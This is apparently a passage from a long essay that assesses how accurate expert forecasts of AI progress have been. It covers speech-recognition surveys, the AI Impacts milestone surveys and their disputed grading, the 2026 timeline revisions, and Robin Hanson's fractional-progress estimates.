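In 2021, four years after Microsoft's and IBM's results on Switchboard, the median respondent still did not expect machines to equal the average transcriber until 2030. That date had not changed since 2015. The wording was the same as in 1997, so nobody had raised the standard: "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". The publicity about parity apparently persuaded the last doubters that machines would reach that level, but did not persuade the typical respondent that they already had.

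The most likely explanation is that the sentence doesn't specify which recordings to use. Someone thinking of telephone calls between strangers could reasonably have called it true by 2021, while someone thinking of meetings, where speakers interrupt each other far from the microphone, could just as reasonably have said it was years away. In the 2015 survey, answers ranged from 2013 to 2136. Moore and Marxer also mention respondents who remarked that some companies already claimed human-level performance on particular tasks, so at least some respondents read the sentence as covering more than those tasks.

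Moore's statement also leaves out how carefully the human transcriber works. Hurried transcribers disagree with one another on more than twice as many words as careful ones do, so two people could agree about every published error rate and still disagree about whether the statement has come true.

### Kurzweil's dates

Six of the statements Moore added in 2003 came from books by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose optimism Kling had attacked. Kurzweil had given dates for them, so his dates can be compared with the median answers of speech researchers.

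| Statement | Kurzweil | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | never | 2050 | 2050 |
| Answering machines converse with callers to find out what they want | 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Most routine business takes place with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between callers | 2000s | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
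| People mostly use computers by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |

By 2021 every date Kurzweil gave had passed, but the median respondent still put all six events in the future. If the respondents were right, he was seven years too early on listening machines and 61 years too early on virtual people. This is good evidence that at least one prominent optimist overrated speech technology.

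The respondents were not neutral, however, and they may have read the statements strictly. Skype Translator, which translates spoken calls, appeared in 2014, and a generous judge could count it as a translating telephone, perhaps five years late. Yet the researchers who answered in 2015 put translating telephones 20 years away, presumably because they required better translations. Three of the other statements depend on what "most" people or businesses do, so they could be false even if the technology worked perfectly.

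### The AI Impacts milestones

A second series of surveys uses more precise wording. Katja Grace started it in 2016 at AI Impacts, which studies forecasts about AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 machine learning researchers to questions about 32 milestones, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023 with only minor edits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

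Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that at least one of the laboratories with the most resources could achieve it within a year, whether or not any of them wanted to. Two milestones concern speech. For transcription, a machine has to "transcribe human speech with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and do it "as well as a typical human can". For synthesis, it has to turn a written passage into a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener".

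The table gives the forecasts for these two milestones and three others. The first column of dates comes from Grace and colleagues, and the other two come from Scott Alexander's essay on the record of AI forecasts, *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

| Milestone | 2016 survey, combined estimate | 2016 survey, median answer | 2022 survey, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
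| Reading a text aloud | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Folding laundry | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 |
| Winning at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Proving publishable theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 |

There are two sets of dates for 2016 because AI Impacts asked its questions in two ways. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible after a fixed number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get the combined estimate. Alexander took the median of the years people gave for a 50% chance.

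These two ways of asking often give different results, although they should give the same one. In 2023, researchers who named years put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Respondents also gave a much later date for automating all occupations (2116) than for automating all tasks (2047), although occupations consist of tasks. Repeating the wording makes the surveys comparable, but it doesn't make any single date reliable.

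In 2023 the forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11. The average date moved one year earlier. Moore's 2003 respondents would have moved it one year later simply because a year had passed.

### How the speech milestones stand in 2026

Machines have probably reached the transcription milestone, though its wording leaves room for doubt. In the closest test, by Patman and Chodroff, Whisper beat people in every condition except pub noise, but a pub counts as a "noisy environment". The listeners were also native speakers of British English, while the milestone requires a variety of accents. However, a typical person finds unfamiliar accents difficult, and recognisers have improved since that test. The milestone also requires only that a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year, even if none exists yet. If machines reached the milestone between 2022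 and 2026, the 2016 forecasts were accurate or somewhat too late.

The evidence on reading aloud is weaker. Lavan and colleagues found that voice clones sounded real, but they tested only single sentences on non-expert listeners. Ivory and colleagues' listeners still did better than chance at telling real voices from synthetic ones. An expert hearing a whole passage would have more information than either group had, and a voice actor reads better than an ordinary person. The 2016 forecasts of 2025 and 2026 therefore look slightly early, but a single well-designed listening test could overturn this judgement.

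### How graders disagreed

In February 2023 a forecasting researcher graded the 2016 survey with the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the respondents gave to a milestone, and o is 1 if machines had reached it and 0 if they had not. Lower scores are better. The respondents scored 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so they had no strong bias towards predicting milestones too early or too late.

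Readers challenged several of the grader's decisions about which milestones machines had reached. On transcription, the grader cited OpenAI's statement that Whisper was very close to human accuracy. OpenAI had compared it with professional transcribers, so the grader reasoned that Whisper must be as good as a typical person. One reader agreed for standard accents in quiet surroundings. But when the reader tried Whisper on an accented recording with background noise, it seemed to do worse than a typical person would, so the reader would have marked the milestone as unreached. One recording is very little evidence, but it matched the conditions that the survey had specified.

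Another dispute concerned a milestone for a program that writes code to sort a list when "given only" a description and some examples. Language models had seen sorting programs in their training data, but the grader thought "given" referred to what the model receives when asked to do the task, and counted the milestone as met. Readers' evidence persuaded the grader to reverse the verdicts on two other milestones. These reversals worsened the respondents' score from 0.19 to 0.21, which removed a third of their lead over someone who always says 50%.

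The word "feasible" also made grading difficult, because outsiders cannot see what a laboratory could build in a year. The grader counted only public achievements. This was practical but stricter than the question, so the grader may have missed feasible milestones that no laboratory had bothered to attempt.

Alexander's tables contradict each other. The table for the 2016 survey dates the transcription milestone to 2022, but the one for the 2022 survey marks it as unreached. The tables disagree in the same way about making a 3D model of a scene from a short video, which the first table dates to 2021. These look like slips. Alexander's short descriptions also leave out some of the original conditions. The description of the transcription milestone omits the noisy environment, and the one for reading aloud omits the voice actor and the expert listener. Anyone who relied on these descriptions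 would be judging easier tasks than the ones in the survey.

### The record over 32 milestones

Alexander concludes that the 2016 respondents did remarkably well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than they had predicted, six came later, and one, high school history essays, came in exactly the year they predicted. His table seems to show seven or eight that came later, depending on whether half a year counts, but that is still fairly balanced.

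The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they had predicted and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Correcting the two apparent slips would raise the count of early milestones to eleven.

This comparison is unfair to the 2022 respondents in one way. Alexander was writing in 2023, and their earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so the only errors he could see were milestones reached earlier than they predicted.

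The eight improbable events are better evidence. If people's 10% estimates are accurate, about three of 32 milestones should arrive before the date to which they gave a 10% chance, and eight did so within a year. But these were not eight separate surprises, because ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones. OpenAI released it three months after the survey ended, while the respondents' predictions implied a wait of four to ten years for those five. Three others had happened before the survey began. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They may have misunderstood why anybody would ask about something that had already happened, but that doesn't explain their predictions for the ChatGPT milestones.

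Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. He thinks people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If an event happens in 2023, a researcher who predicted "six years" in 2016 was off by one year, but the same answer in 2022 was off by five. To test this, he measured how far the predicted dates had moved between the two surveys. They would have moved six years later if people were repeating the same number, and not at all if people had learned nothing new and kept their original estimates. The median movement was three years.

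Moore had found the same habit among speech researchers, about twice as strong. The speech researchers kept postponing events that really were slow to arrive, while the AI researchers of 2022 postponed some that were only months away.

The respondents were also poor at judging which milestones would come first. For the 2022 survey, Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

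### Theorems, laundry and Angry Birds

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. The milestone requires a machine to prove theorems fit for today's top journals "routinely and autonomously". The median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In 2023, the combined estimate was still 22 years for this milestone and 27 years for a new one, solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

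The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, is one of those problems. Their proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. OpenAI's results on 372 open problems suggest that such work is becoming routine.

Even so, a strict judge could refuse to count either milestone as reached on this evidence. The one about famous problems requires a solution "without more input from humans", and Alpöge says he suggested the combination of ideas that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis started from. The one about publishable theorems includes "generating the theorems to prove", but people had posed the problems OpenAI gave its model. These conditions were in the surveys from the start, so the judge would not be moving the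 goalposts. But such a ruling would not make the forecasters right about mathematics, because they expected machines to take decades to prove such results, and machines took a few years.

Laundry and Angry Birds had looked much easier. The laundry milestone requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and the Angry Birds milestone requires a program to beat the best human players on new levels. The 2016 respondents expected both by about 2022, but neither had happened by 2023. They had been 90% sure that a program would win at Angry Birds by the time Alexander graded their forecasts, and they were not wrong with such confidence on any other milestone. The status of both milestones in 2026 is less clear than that of theorem-proving, partly because few laboratories have much reason to work on an old video game.

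Angry Birds may well have been feasible in the survey's sense for years. Someone discussing the 2023 grading pointed out that a program can easily measure how well each shot does, which makes the game well suited to training by trial and error. If nobody tries, the lack of a result reflects researchers' priorities. Laundry is different, because a robot that folds it quickly would be worth money. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey still expected AI to manage this within ten years.

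People can use these surveys to argue that experts underrate AI if they cite only the forecasts about theorems, or that experts overrate it if they cite only those about laundry. Most people find folding a shirt far easier than proving a theorem, and the forecasters seem to have assumed that machines would too. Hofstadter had similarly relied on what humans find difficult when he expected a chess champion to need general intelligence.

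### The revisions of November 2026

In 2026 some forecasters changed their dates much faster than the respondents in any of these surveys. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI takes over all coding by 2027. By January 2026 they expected this in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Their dates then moved earlier, and in April Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

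The group made a much larger change on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

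Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They deserve credit for stating that probability beforehand, because it let them see plainly that the model had failed.

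Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of the methods use data about the same company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it appears.

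It may also be hard to tell when the new milestones have been reached. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather use AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. Companies don't have to make that choice, so people could argue for some time about whether one would. The automated coder involves a similar hypothetical choice about programmers. It is a different milestone from the superhuman researcher, so we can't treat the 2026 dates as successive answers to the same question.

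Other forecasters reacted less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. Naam argues that work inside the companies points to slower progress, because the length of the tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026).

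In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance to a similar event with a deadline one year earlier, so the two sides differ less on this question than their headline dates of 2027 and 2040 suggest.

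## Experts' estimates of the distance to human level

The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers about the past rather than asking them to predict dates, and concluded from their answers that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and returned to one of its conferences in 2012 to present a paper. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability, the part of AI he knew best, had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. He then asked other experienced researchers how much of the distance to human level their own subfields had covered in twenty years, and whether progress was noticeably speeding up.

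### The answers

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same pace, the number of years left is

T/f − T

If 20 years of progress covered 5% of the distance to human level, the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate, leaving 380. If it covered 10%, the whole distance would take 200 years, leaving 180. The table applies this formula to the answers Hanson collected up to 2017, mostly from people he met at conferences and private events.

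| Year | Researcher | Field | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | none | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | – | over 1,980 |
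| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | – | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | – | 380 |
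| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | already at human level | – | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | – | over 3,980 |

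Nine of the 13 percentages are between 5% and 10%. Constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) was at human level before the twenty years began. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand the eye and brain rather than how well machines see.

Nobody reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but four people did between 2014 and 2016. By then neural networks had begun to replace older methods in speech recognition and elsewhere. The formula doesn't account for these reports because it assumes a constant pace.

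Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, gave no percentage. He told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from "not usable to usable" in twenty years. He said that deeper question answering still had a long way to go, while search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the other answers in a table but notes that Norvig's seems hard to fit into it. A recogniser becomes usable when its error rate is low enough for some task, which can happen early or late on the way to human level. Three years after Norvig's remark, Microsoft's recogniser equalled IBM's human baseline on Switchboard.

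### Defining the field in advance

In 2013 Hanson clarified that he wanted estimates for a field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. He wanted to avoid the selection bias that arises when people define a field in hindsight around whatever has gone well. For example, someone who defined a field in 2013 as "recommending films to customers" would find enormous progress, because the field only got its name once the method worked.

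Hanson's rule also guards against the opposite bias, because it still counts the problems researchers have solved. Researchers tend to stop working on a problem once they have solved it, so the field they know today consists mostly of unsolved problems. If they judge progress by today's field, they leave out their own successes, much as the AI effect would predict.

But the first answers came in before he spelled out the rule, so respondents may not have applied it consistently. The rule also leaves human level undefined. Mitchell and Dollar could both have remembered their fields in the early 1990s accurately and still have had very different ideas of what reaching human level would mean.

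### The larger survey

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in its 2016 survey, the first of the series that includes the milestone forecasts. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates 107 of the answers, leaving out those from people who thought their area had already arrived. (HLAI stands for human-level AI.) The results are median years from 2020:

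| Respondents | Years to human level |
|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all answers | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 142 |

A 5% answer in 2012 implied another 380 years. Eight of those had passed by 2020, which leaves Hanson's figure of 372. Told of the difference between the surveys, Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience explains part of the difference, since the estimate rises from 36 to 142 years when the 2016 sample is restricted in the same way. But only eight people in that sample had twenty years' experience, and their median is still less than half of Hanson's figure.

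AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans give longer estimates. Newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent advances, or most of the progress may really have happened recently. In the second case, the two groups can disagree without either being mistaken about the past. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 10% in the next five. A veteran of all 20 years reports 15%, which leaves about 113 years at that pace. A newcomer who saw only the last five years reports that the field covered 10 of the remaining 95 points, which leaves about 43 years at that pace.

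In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had accelerated. The newcomers had the more relevant experience if this was the start of a lasting change, but the veterans did if it was a temporary burst, because they had also seen progress between bursts. The percentages alone can't show which it was.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Fractional progress also depends on how one measures distance. Nobody told Hanson's respondents which scale to use, and most of their fields had no agreed score. Telephone speech recognition has one, so we can calculate how much the choice of scale matters.

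In 1995, IBM's word error rate (WER) was 43%, which was 37.9 percentage points above IBM's human baseline of 5.1%. By 2000 the best single recogniser had a WER of 19.3%, so the field had covered 23.7 points, or 63%, of the distance to that baseline.

A logarithmic scale gives equal credit for equal proportional reductions, so that going from 40% to 20% counts the same as going from 10% to 5%. For an error rate E, the share of the distance covered is then

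ln(43 / E) / ln(43 / 5.1)

which is only 38% for 2000. With the older human estimate of 4%, the two shares would be 61% and 34%.

| Year | WER | Covered, in percentage points | Covered, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| 2000 | 19.3% | 63% | 38% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 92% | 79% |
| 2017 | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |

Percentage points are useful for measuring how many mistakes a user no longer has to correct. The logarithmic scale may be better for judging how much work is left if halving the errors takes about the same effort each time, but in this case it didn't. The error rate fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000, 6% a year from 2000 to 2015, and 20% a year from 2015 to 2017. The first rate is unreliable because the 1995 figure comes from a different test set, and the calls tested in 2000 may have been easier.

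Someone who applied Hanson's formula in 2000 would have predicted human level in 2003 from the percentage points and in 2008 from the logarithms. Both dates were far too early because progress soon slowed. Someone who repeated the exercise in 2015, measuring progress since 2000 on the same 20 Switchboard calls, would have predicted about 2019 from the points and late 2022 from the logarithms. These dates were too late because neural networks were improving quickly. Neither scale was reliably better, and even on a task where progress was measured, the formula failed whenever the pace changed.

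### Money, computing power and the last stretch

The main objection to Hanson's calculation is that it assumes steady progress, even though the resources behind that progress grow exponentially. This can cause a large error. Suppose someone has $1, which grows by 10% a year, and wants $10 billion. After about 217 years they have $1 billion, which is 10% of the goal. If they multiply that time by ten, they will expect to need about 2,170 years in total, but they will reach $10 billion in only about 24 more.

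On a logarithmic scale, they would be 10% of the way when they had $10. That takes about 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives roughly the right answer. Hanson's 5% could be misleading in the same way if a field's abilities compound, but it could be accurate if his respondents were already thinking on something like a logarithmic scale.

The critics also put this objection in terms of computing power. The amount available to AI researchers grew by a factor of about 1,000 in the twenty years before Hanson's survey. If each further 5% of the distance took another thousandfold increase, the remaining 95% would take 10⁵⁷ times as much computing power. A more careful calculation, based on the falling price of computing and the growth of the world economy, gives a factor of 10⁵³ over 372 years. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and 10⁵³ times that is far more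 computation than anyone thinks the evolution of animal brains involved. Since evolution produced human intelligence, the critics conclude that progress must be faster over the last part of the distance than over the first.

They also point to chimpanzees. Most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the history of life, and a human brain is less than ten times as big as a chimpanzee's. On this view, a small, late addition produced most of what people value.

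One reply is that computing power may not be the obstacle. If researchers lack the right ideas, vast amounts of computing could still leave them stuck, and the 10⁵³ is only a by-product of waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson answers the chimpanzee argument differently, saying that a human without culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his view, a few modest improvements let people learn from one another and accumulate skills over generations. If so, comparing human and chimpanzee brains exaggerates what a small increase in brain size can do.

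Growth in computing has sped up. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about six years. If a thousandfold increase still moved a field 5% of the way to human level, fields would now advance as far in six years as they had in twenty.

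Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* based a forecast on this kind of growth. Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI might need, for example by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would be able to afford it. The report's dates centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), its assumptions about computing held up well, but most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the original date looks about twenty years too late. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so that judgment rests on newer forecasts. Switching from Hanson's scale to Cotra's brought the date forward by centuries, and forecasters have since moved it earlier again.

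Forecasts based on recent trends can also underestimate progress. In March 2025 Todd estimated what abilities AI would have by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. By October 2026 he had concluded that his estimates were too low.

### What happened to the individual estimates

We can test the estimates from Hanson's respondents by projecting the pace they described to 2026. Mitchell's 5% in 2012 would have grown to 8.5%. In language, Cardie's estimate would have reached 33% and Kautz's 15%. Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping would still be under 2%.

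Language has clearly done better than that. In the early 1990s, language researchers worked on tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions about texts. Current models do these about as well as most people, and often better. Norvig's exception in 2014 was deeper question answering. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects, is a demanding test of this. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a prediction that a model would score 75% on it by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The prediction was therefore nearly right but about a year early, and the pace of one percentage point a year implied by Cardie's answer looks much too slow.

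Few people could answer more than a small part of that exam, so a model can score below 100% without being below human level. The exam also doesn't test whether a model can follow a long, confused conversation, so a high score doesn't prove human-level language ability.

Analogical reasoning is harder to judge. Mitchell had worked with Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solved puzzles about strings of letters, such as what *ijk* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. In the early 2020s one critic of Hanson's survey gave ten such puzzles to an OpenAI language model, which got nine right. In the tenth, it had to say what *z* should become if *a* becomes *ab*. It answered *zb*, but the intended answer was probably *zy*, which runs backwards from the end of the alphabet. Ten puzzles are a small sample, and the model may have seen similar ones in its training data.

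These puzzles were a central part of Mitchell's field in 1992, so under Hanson's rule we have to count them. But researchers had chosen them as a simplified version of the broader ability to notice that two apparently unrelated things have the same structure. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined two quite different ideas, which is closer to that ability. However, Alpöge suggested the combination, so it isn't clear how much credit for the analogy belongs to Claude. A figure of 8.5% looks too low, but nobody has a scale for determining the right one.

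Dollar's estimate for grasping has the best chance of being right. The laundry milestone is a reasonable test of it, because a robot has to pick up soft cloth that never lies the same way twice. No robot had matched a shop employee by 2023. The critic who tried the letter puzzles thought grasping had covered at least another 10% of the distance in about a decade, and might be near human level in simulation. But simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones, and the critic's estimate was also only an impression. Dollar had also told Hanson that progress was accelerating, so the figure of nearly 2,000 years comes from the formula and is not his own forecast.

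Very long estimates can seem modest, like an admission of ignorance. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, recalls saying that for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. He meant this to express radical uncertainty, but he now counts himself among those who failed to foresee generative AI. Someone who is truly uncertain should take a date ten years away as seriously as one a thousand years away, but dividing 20 years by a small percentage gives only the distant date.

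### Hanson's defence

Hanson gave his fullest defence of the method in the 2019 interview. He agreed that researchers usually say 40 or 50 years when asked for a date, but he didn't think we should believe them, because people thinking about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and neglect the messy details. He compared this to the way people confidently expect a happy marriage but are less sure how next week will go with the person they are seeing. He argued that a researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of problems, by contrast, knows which obstacles remain.

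The 2016 survey gives him some support. Answers about machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, while answers about a narrower area implied 44. The whole field presumably can't reach human level before its parts do, so the broad estimates should not be shorter. People do seem to see more difficulties when they think about something specific.

He also argued that experience keeps researchers from reading too much into a demonstration. In the 1960s some people thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. Veterans who see AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading go player in 2016, can list the simplifications that made the problem manageable. His warning was sound for game-playing programs, as Deep Blue had shown. It applies less well to language models, because a single model now does tasks from many of the subfields that Hanson's respondents had treated separately.

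Hanson had reason to expect otherwise, because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of problems, and that most innovation comes in small steps. On that view, fields advance more or less separately, and the typical field is a good guide to the whole. He said in 2019 that he would change his mind if single innovations greatly improved a system's performance, and that past experience stops being relevant when researchers have new kinds of tools and problems. But his method gives no warning of such a change. The first experts answered in 2012, when neural networks were already transforming speech recognition, and none of them mentioned any acceleration.

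The success of language models changed Hanson's mind very little. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that it would not arrive within thirty years. He recalled that impressive demonstrations had led him to leave graduate school to work on AI in the 1980s, and that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He concluded that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts, but his own survey had asked people to judge such distances. He can keep both claims only if long experience makes people much better at judging them.

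His later argument depends less on anyone's judgement. He pointed out that the economy paid far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share was tiny and rising very slowly, and he thought the time to worry about AI displacing people was when that share was high. In 2019, the year before GPT-3 appeared, he had already named the automation of US jobs as a possible measure of AI progress, so he didn't invent an economic standard to avoid admitting that language models were impressive.

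In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to the AI boom. GPT here means "general purpose technology", such as steam power or electricity. Businesses took decades to get the full value from these technologies because they had to reorganise around them, and he expects the same of AI. He recommends watching economic growth and the share of people in work. Naam's finding that models manage only short tasks inside AI companies fits this view. But slow adoption doesn't show that human-level ability is far away, since a machine could match people at most tasks years before employers had reorganised to use it.

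Hanson still expects a dramatic change in the long run. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which it might double every few months. The disagreement is mainly about whether past trends will continue.

Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020) records that Hanson bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and lost. A billion dollars is a tiny fraction of what the world pays its workers, so the result is compatible with a date of 2150. But revenue is the kind of evidence he trusts most, and he underestimated how soon people would pay for the technology.
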